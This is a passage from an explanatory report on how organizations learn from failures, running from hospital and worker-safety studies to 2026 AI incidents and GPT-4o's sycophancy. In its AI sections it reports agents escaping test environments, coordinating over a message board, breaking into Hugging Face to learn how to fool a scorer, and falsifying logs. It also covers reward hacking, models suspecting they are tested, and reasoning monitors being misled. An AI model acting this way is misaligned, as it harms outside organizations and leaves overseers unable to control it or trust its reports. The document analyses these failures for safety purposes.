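Later results are mixed. Oddleifson, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Hospital Performance Metrics and Market Share*, looked at US hospitals in the late 2010s. For hip and knee replacements, which patients can plan, each extra percentage point in the complication rate was associated with a market share 4.2 points lower. They found no significant link between market share and deaths after a heart attack or bypass surgery. They adjusted for each hospital's number of beds, which may hide some of the effect, because a hospital that attracts patients is likely to add beds. In the Netherlands, *Measuring Active Purchasing in Healthcare* found that quality had no significant effect on changes in providers' market shares.

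### Injured workers in Oregon

When a firm injures its workers, its customers lose nothing and usually never hear about it. Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, tested whether such firms nevertheless fail sooner. They followed more than 100,000 organizations in the US state of Oregon from 1989 to 2014. They measured safety by disabling injury claims, in which a worker misses at least three days of work or is likely to be permanently disabled. They chose serious injuries because firms are more likely to report them. They counted an organization as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

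Organizations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, a summary from Fisher College of Business, where one of the researchers teaches. Most of the research team had expected safe firms to last longer because they should find it easier to attract and keep good workers.

The pattern was strongest among large, old firms. Firms with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive if they had claims, unless those claims exceeded about $9 million a quarter, a level hardly any firm would reach. Firms with fewer than 30 employees gained little or no survival advantage from having claims. High claims costs were more likely to harm the survival of small, young or fast-growing firms.

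The researchers' explanation is that safety costs money. In *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, researcher Anthony Veltri says that a firm becomes more productive but has more accidents as it adds work and removes slack. Fines may also be tiny compared with the cost of a safe workplace. This explanation is plausible, but the data could not test it.

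There is a simpler way to get the same result. A firm that stays open for longer has more time to record a claim. Imagine that half of all firms close after 2 years and half after 20, and that every firm has a 5% chance of a claim each year, which makes no difference to its survival. About 10% of the short-lived firms will have had a claim, compared with 64% of the long-lived ones:

$$1-0.95^{2} \approx 0.10, \qquad 1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

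Firms with a claim then last 17.6 years on average, compared with 7.1 for firms without one. Although claims have no effect on survival here, they appear to make firms last two and a half times as long, a much bigger effect than the one in Oregon.

The usual remedy is to compare firms of the same age. For example, a study could take firms still open after ten years and check whether those that have already had a claim close sooner after that point than those that have not. The Oregon researchers tracked claims costs by quarter, which is the kind of data this comparison needs. Fisher College of Business lists their controls as staff turnover, growth, output per worker, industry and calendar time, some of them measured indirectly. These controls would not fix the problem on their own, because two firms can match on all of them and still differ widely in age.

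The small firms offer a clue. Bad timing should make claims look helpful there too, yet the researchers found little or no benefit. Either their method dealt with the timing, or claims really do hurt small firms and the two effects roughly cancel out. The harm from very costly claims is also hard to explain by extra time at risk, which pushes in the opposite direction. (A firm that is about to close might see a burst of claims from workers who expect to lose their jobs, though.)

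Firm size is another difficulty. A firm with 5,000 workers will have more claims than one with 150, and it is also less likely to close, whatever its attitude to safety. A comparison of firms "with more than 100 employees" includes both, so size could still distort the result.

The link between injuries and longer survival does not prove that carelessness helps firms survive. Pagell and colleagues also draw a milder conclusion that is easier to accept, that relying on the market does not produce safe workplaces. Firms that survive longer have more time to record injuries, which could hide a modest survival penalty for unsafe employers. But there is no sign of a penalty large enough to drive them out of an industry, except perhaps among small firms with very expensive injuries.

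### Who gets hurt

Buyers can punish an unsafe firm more directly than anyone else, by taking their money elsewhere. The hospital results suggest that they do so when someone competent can judge quality for them and the better choice costs no more. Airline passengers have just as strong a motive, since their lives are at stake, but they can't tell which airline to avoid.

Workers often know about the hazards, and they can quit or demand higher pay, which would raise the firm's costs. But leaving a job is harder than choosing another airline, and insurance covers much of the cost of an injury. If Oregon is typical, pressure from workers is too weak to determine which large firms survive.

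People who are neither customers nor employees cannot punish an unsafe firm by refusing to buy from it or by quitting. In Savage's model, an airline takes account of bystanders on the ground only because the law makes it compensate them. In practice, an airline's efforts to keep its passengers alive also give some protection to people under its flight path, because the same crash can kill both. A chemical plant's neighbors have no such protection from its emissions, which do not harm its customers, and companies under Responsible Care were slower than others to reduce theirs.

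None of the studies of airlines, hospitals or Oregon employers measured harm to outsiders separately, so the argument that markets do little to remove firms that harm outsiders rests mostly on theory. That argument would apply to an AI developer whose model helps someone defraud a stranger. The developer's customers lose nothing, and the developer loses something only if a court or regulator makes it pay.

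## How AI developers handled breaches of their test environments in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that AI agents had left closed test environments and entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. In some cases, the agents had passed messages to one another before leaving. To learn from such a breach, a company has to notice it, find out why it happened, change something, and later check that the change holds. Both companies have published a good deal about the first three steps. There is less evidence on whether the changes hold, because only a few months have passed and because newer models often suspect that they are being tested.

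### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's breach happened during tests of how well models can attack software. The company ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the models' full capabilities. The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) and the accompanying technical report.

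| 2026 | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handle the July outage do not know how much this matters |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents' activity brings down an internal service | Staff take the service offline, revoke credentials and block the routes they know about |
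| July 7–8 | Agents reach the internet again | Cybersecurity tests have just resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| July 19–21 | A new alert leads to the agents | Staff stop the tests, make the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and announce it the next day |

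Staff had come across the problem three times in the eight weeks before July 19. The responders on June 27 got furthest. They connected the alert to a particular test and to the message board, but they let the test continue. When the service failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know the message board existed, although colleagues had identified it eight days earlier.

The technical report includes the June 27 decision, but the blog post's 16-entry timeline does not. The two documents also differ slightly on blame. OpenAI writes in the blog post that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, and in the technical report that they "could have".

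Letting the test run was probably less careless than it looks now. A test of hacking skill naturally sets off hacking alarms, so responders who trace an alarm to such a test may think they have explained it. They may also have been used to such incidents. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The employee said models had broken out before and staff always tried to patch the hole, but nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do. This account comes from a single source, but it fits the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

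The repair in early July fixed a fault without dealing with its cause. Staff closed the known routes and rebuilt the service, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Staff did go beyond a patch by telling the affected software's maker about the flaw on July 6.

OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught all this. They check the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and they covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the responders on June 27 had two weeks to act.

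Missing the early signs may also have made the later breach more likely. OpenAI trains models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Misbehavior that goes unnoticed in training can therefore be reinforced, whereas a near miss that an airline overlooks doesn't train its planes to repeat it. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they weren't supposed to be in. OpenAI later found that both behaviors had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It had also trained that model during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available.

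### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

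The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI asked the investigators back twice, first to answer questions about how it had selected the data, and then to give them a more complete set after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They relied on AI agents for much of the reading, and say these agents are often unreliable.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the May events, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and the company's own investigation and planned changes. The outside investigators could therefore study why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff had missed the signs or whether the remedies were adequate. Details of who at OpenAI saw what, and when, come from the company's own account.

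OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. The US agency that investigates air accidents doesn't face this risk, because it doesn't need an airline's invitation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

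The outside work was still useful because it led to a somewhat different diagnosis. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A developer can keep answers out of reach of agents that want them, but that won't help much if the agents want to deceive the scorer. According to both reports, the agents misunderstood the scoring and most of their effort was unnecessary. Many already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

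The two reports also differ on how far the agents succeeded in falsifying records of their own work. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The outsiders found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. Even small falsifications matter because investigators of future incidents will depend on such records.

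METR has since asked for more access in such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar events and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see what changes. Such experiments could test OpenAI's theory that rewards for cheating during training contributed to the breach, which was not possible from six days of reading transcripts.

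### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the test that had led to the attack, and by July 25 it had stopped all work with the main model involved. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Some of that work was slowly resuming by August 26, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI describes the cost and delay as significant.

Several of the permanent changes correspond to particular failures. Chain-of-thought monitoring is now required when training or testing any model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the attack. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

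This rule seems aimed at what happened on June 27, though it might not have prevented it. The responders that day had a correct explanation for the alert. If "this is only a test" counts as a false alarm, the same staff could follow the new rule and still let the agents continue. A lot depends on how OpenAI trains people to use the rule. OpenAI is less specific about the changes that would prevent a repeat of late May, when one team's observation did not reach the right people. It promises clearer rules on when to raise a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run.

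OpenAI is also separating its test environments more thoroughly, with independent layers of protection so that one failure does not give access to everything. Under the heading "Changes made", it lists finished work together with tools it "is developing", including one for quickly stopping tests across the company.

Other changes address the agents' behavior. The test that led to the breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is therefore expanding training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. This training addresses a cause of the breach that better network security would not fix.

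OpenAI already had much of the protection it needed but had not applied it to its own tests. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The company had good reason to leave out the filters that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching the agents' reasoning.

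In Argyris's terms, most of these changes are single-loop learning, because they make the same program of tests safer. The training pause comes closer to double-loop learning because it puts the schedule itself in question, but it is temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed or paused some work and joined a call for the industry to pace itself, but "neither is stopping," according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

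### Anthropic searches its own records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching their records for similar events. It found three incidents the next day. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to another organization's systems. Anthropic told the three organizations and the testing company on July 27, though it could not reach one of them at first, and published its findings on July 30.

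Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. This statement is unusually clear evidence of a firm learning from another firm's failure. Researchers who study banks and airlines have to infer such learning from statistics. Anthropic also urged other developers to check their records.

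The disclosure also did Anthropic harm that it could have avoided by staying quiet, since the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI could hardly have kept its breach quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reported it to the police, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

Anthropic did much worse at noticing the incidents. The earliest of the three happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The immediate cause of the incidents was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Both believed that the environment had no internet connection, and neither had checked carefully enough. Real-time monitoring would have helped, as Anthropic acknowledges, and so would a more thorough review of the transcripts afterwards.

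The July search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, a breach in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August only because it was assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing its own investigation. The breach was in a batch of test runs that had also had internet access.

KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes the fourth incident as the latest in a growing list. The list has grown partly because of searches for such incidents. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

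### An explanation that Anthropic took back

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, so Claude apparently mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It also took some comfort that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognized that its target was real.

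Much of this did not hold up under closer examination. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic reached this conclusion by restarting the models from points in the middle of the incidents, altering the evidence in front of them and watching what they did, a method unavailable to most accident investigators. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed the behavior of Claude Mythos 5, which was involved in the incident that worries Anthropic most. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The most reassuring finding from July had been that the newest model stopped of its own accord, but it went on attacking in most of the repeats,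 so its restraint may have been luck.

The July post shows that a company in a hurry to publish can quickly draw the wrong lesson. It also fits the tendency to see another firm's failure as different in kind from one's own. But Anthropic had labeled the account preliminary, kept investigating, and corrected itself in public within about two months. Waiting for a complete explanation would have left other developers without a warning over the summer.

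Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but it has better evidence about what causes recklessness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. Rewarding cheating can therefore produce this kind of behavior, but the experiment doesn't prove that it caused these incidents.

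### What Anthropic changed, before and after

Anthropic had been working on both problems for months before July. In early 2025 it had noticed only late in training that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat for rewards. It learned from this by building tools to catch such behavior, which it extended with each new generation of models. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating.

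But by spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check the ones its tools flagged. This fits Hannan and Freeman's definition of inertia as adapting more slowly than conditions change. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and returned them to use only after fixing them. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

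Anthropic also began a large security effort in April, which took about 150 product engineers off their normal work. That month, according to Booth, it had disclosed an earlier warning, in which a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from a model that should not have been able to send one. The security effort focused on protecting Anthropic's own systems from attackers and from the company's own agents, but the incidents were happening in tests that ran elsewhere. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic writes, especially those run by outside companies.

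After the July incidents, the developer paused the cybersecurity tests and some training, then added several layers of protection. A new monitor blocks an agent's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models without the usual safeguards now have to commit to working without an internet connection by default, confirming this before every test, making sure that each task has a solution, and watching the agents in real time. They also commit to telling a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that there is no internet, because that may turn out to be false.

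Some of these rules come from OpenAI's experience as much as Anthropic's. Claude had used access that somebody had left open, but OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, so Anthropic strengthened its own closed environments as well. By August 31, Anthropic's internal and external cybersecurity tests were running again under the new rules.

When Anthropic later tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the real-time blockers reliably caught the behavior. But a second set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written argument that nothing was real misled the monitor too. OpenAI's monitoring could have the same weakness because it relies heavily on reading models' reasoning, though its monitors also check what agents do.

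### Breaches outside the closed environment

In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions against a real software project. A closed network would not have prevented this incident. The institute reported it on August 4 and says no harm resulted.

It published a fuller analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its behavior. Anthropic's own analysis that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty",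 whereas the July post had described a misconfigured test.

Also in October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude in tests and in the company's own internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions. These actions sound much milder than breaking into a company, and Anthropic's earlier search had ruled out only further cases as severe as the first four. Anthropic responded by removing live internet access from its internal evaluations.

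This change extends a lesson that Anthropic had first applied to cybersecurity tests. It is more reliable than telling staff to be careful, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a problem in time. But it makes tests less realistic, since a model that works for customers on the live web will behave there in ways that a sealed copy may not reveal. It also doesn't address the actions that took place in internal use, outside any test.

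### Whether the changes hold

The most direct check would be to see whether breaches become rarer, but they were rare to begin with. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If the true rate stayed exactly the same, the chance of no incident in the next $N$ runs would be

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{141{,}006}\right)^{N}$$

which falls below 5% only after about 141,000 runs. Anthropic would therefore need roughly as many clean runs as it searched in July before anyone could say with much confidence, from the count alone, that things had improved. It would also have to be sure that it was catching every incident, and the July search had missed one.

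Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported on a later test in a deliberately weakened environment, where Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The newer models did better in both tests, but the tests differ, so the four figures don't form a single trend.

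A model may behave better because its habits have improved or because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December that an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests.

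A little arithmetic shows how much difference suspicion could make. Let $s$ be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, $a$ the rate at which it breaks the limits when it does, and $b$ the rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

$$r = sa + (1-s)b$$

Suppose the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of runs and never broke the limits in those runs. A measured rate of 3.1% would then mean that it broke them in about 78% of the remaining runs. If suspicion made no difference, the rate in the remaining runs would also be 3.1%. This is only an illustration, because the 96% comes from a different test and a model can consider a possibility without believing it. But it shows that a safe model and one that is safe only when it thinks somebody is checking could produce the same test result.

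In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was not real. A model may attack targets more readily if it thinks they are imaginary, and may hold back if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, so real behavior could be better or worse than the tests suggest.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion doesn't explain all of the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the test, close to Mythos 5.2's 3.1%. If Opus 5.5 is among the recent models that voiced suspicion less often, it achieved a similar score with less suspicion. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it on a test the company had kept out of training. But without a clear root cause, Anthropic can't be sure which of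 its changes helped and therefore which it must keep.

On October 20, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

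The review assesses Anthropic's position in July, so it can't show whether the changes made since then have worked. But if models' limited ability is the main thing keeping the risk low, a year without incidents wouldn't show that the safeguards work, and the risk will rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR's separate investigation of the four Anthropic incidents has a better chance of testing the safeguards. Anthropic says the agreement lets METR look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with its investigators. METR initially has eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI.

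## How AI developers respond to failures in released products

OpenAI and Anthropic published far more about their 2026 breaches than developers usually do about a failure. Most known failures happen in products that people already use, and outsiders learn about them mainly from the press. Researchers have used collections of press reports to estimate how often anyone responds. Estimates from the same database are about 5% or about 95% of incidents, depending on what counts as a response.

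### How often companies respond

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and their 4,743 reports. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official public response from the developer of the system or the organization using it. They had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents, or 5% of all incidents. Among incidents added since the tagging began, the share was 5.8%.

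The researchers then read all 638 reports on those 48 incidents and found that the 5% figure was too high. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements made voluntarily by a company responsible for the incident. (The paper says "5 out of the 64" at one point, but its other figures fit 163.) The rest were reactions from victims, schools and legislators, or comments to journalists or regulators that often blamed a supplier or the user. The official statements included one from Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay had begun posting racist messages within a day of its release, and one from the operator of a security robot that had run into a toddler at a shopping center. The companies said they intended to learn, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

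A response was no more likely when it was clear who was responsible. The same company had built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. With only 48 incidents, that gap could be due to chance.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, counted responses much more broadly. They took one article for each of 9,705 entries in three databases and had a language model list every action anyone had taken in response to the incident. The model found at least one action in 71% of entries, and in 1,136 of the 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. But these actions included lawsuits, government investigations and sometimes just safety advice to the public. The study also could not separate actions companies had taken from those they had only announced. So somebody nearly always responds to an incident that makes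 the news, but these counts don't measure how often the developer changes anything.

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks, and these disclosures provide another kind of record. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to filings the companies involved made before and afterwards. The companies themselves reported 33 of these incidents (1.7%). In another 23 cases (about 1%), a company revised an existing warning to refer to the particular product, technology or harm.

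In 1,049 incidents, the company had not been warning investors about the kind of risk involved, and it disclosed that kind of risk afterwards in only 9% of these cases. Companies did broaden their warnings over time, as the share of incidents whose kind of risk was missing from the filings both before and after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure rose for many kinds of risk at the same time after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that companies were reacting more to AI's new prominence than to their own failures.

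Company filings are poor evidence of whether faults were repaired, since a company can fix a fault thoroughly and have no reason to tell investors. The study also leaves out developers that were not filing with the US regulator, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet, Google's parent.

### What the databases leave out

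All of these studies rely on incidents reported in the press, mostly in English. Reporters write about sudden and alarming events, so databases miss harms that build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines AI incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence and subtle persuasion as examples. These harms rarely produce a single event to report.

Databases also miss most repairs. If engineers retrain a model or tighten a filter without announcing it, an observer sees an incident with no response. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies have a legal reason to keep quiet, because a frank account of what went wrong may become evidence in a lawsuit. Many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which can serve some of the same purposes without using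 the word "harm". The low response rates therefore measure public statements and could greatly understate what companies do.

The third gap is the amount of use. The number of incidents in a database, $C$, is roughly

$$C = r \times E \times h$$

where $E$ is the number of times people use a system, $h$ is the share of uses that cause harm, and $r$ is the share of harmful uses that somebody records. The database shows only $C$.

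*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) estimates how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| With a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
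| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds, while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The database alone would make the problem look six times as bad as before.

These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and OpenAI had measured its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true shares are probably lower than 60% and 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both had grown. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

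### Inside one company's incident records

Microsoft's internal records avoid some of these problems, because its engineers log failures that never reach the press. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in the services through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models and other generative AI. People reported 38.3% of these incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents reported by monitors in the AI services, compared with 3.8% in the others.

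This was partly because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of software. Monitors can also detect an unresponsive server much more easily than a wrong or harmful answer, and users often reported bad answers themselves.

Most of these incidents had little to do with safety. Among the serious ones, half involved slow or unavailable services and 36% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a content filter that stopped working. The 38.3% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of dangerous answers that Microsoft's monitors miss, though it suggests that a developer relying on monitors alone would miss many problems.

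Faulty code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents in the study, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. More often they improvised, waited for the service to recover or went back to an earlier version. This resembles the hospital nurses who borrowed linen from another ward, although the engineers may well have repaired the code later. The study recorded only how they stopped each incident. They also improvised less often than their colleagues on other cloud services, in 22% of cases compared with 55%.

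Some evidence suggests that companies can keep lessons after the people who learned them leave. Engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide. But companies tend to write guides for problems they have seen before, and familiar problems are probably easier to solve anyway.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

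OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

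Before the update's release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's published rules for its models also explicitly discouraged flattery, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

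The users' approval was weak evidence here, since people may rate a model highly because it flatters them. A trial like this can't reveal that fault, no matter how many users take part.

After releasing the update, OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used it. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

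OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised better training, more tests and more ways for users to adjust the model's personality. It didn't mention the testers' doubts. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2, which Willison (2025) compared to "a good outage postmortem".

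OpenAI also promised more in its second account. It would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the trials with users looked good. This comes close to what Argyris called double-loop learning, because OpenAI was promising to change the rule under which good numbers had outweighed testers' impressions.

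### Whether the flattery came back

OpenAI visibly kept one part of the promise. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from a new test with prompts designed to invite flattery. The latest version of GPT-4o gave flattering answers 14.5% of the time, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5. The GPT-4o figure shows that withdrawing the April update had reversed a sudden increase in flattery but left a milder form of the problem.

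Figures on self-harm conversations support the same conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's published results that about 60% of the default model's replies in challenging self-harm conversations were undesirable until July 2025. The share fell to about 20% after GPT-5's release in August and to about 8% after an update in October. Going along with someone's suicidal thoughts is a more specific failure than flattery, but the two overlap. If the estimate is roughly right, ChatGPT's default model often handled such conversations badly for three months after the withdrawal.

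The lawsuits mostly concern GPT-4o in general, rather than the few days in April. The best known comes from the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself. According to a summary by Popchanovska and colleagues, the parents allege that ChatGPT gave him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. He died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flawed update, so the update cannot have contributed. If the allegations are true, the version OpenAI went back to at the end of April also had dangerous faults. After the lawsuit, OpenAI said it was working on easier access to emergency services and stronger protections for teenagers.

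Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings about its flattery. Plaintiffs have an interest in describing a harm as foreseeable. But if a court makes OpenAI hand over its records, the public may learn more about the original release decision than it could from any incident database.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep GPT-4o. When it replaced the model with GPT-5, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days the company gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. It did not remove the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

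### Grok's repeated failures

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. It answers questions publicly on X, the social network Elon Musk also owns. It had at least four well-known failures between February 2025 and January 2026.

| Date | What happened | Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had changed the instructions without asking | xAI removed the instruction |
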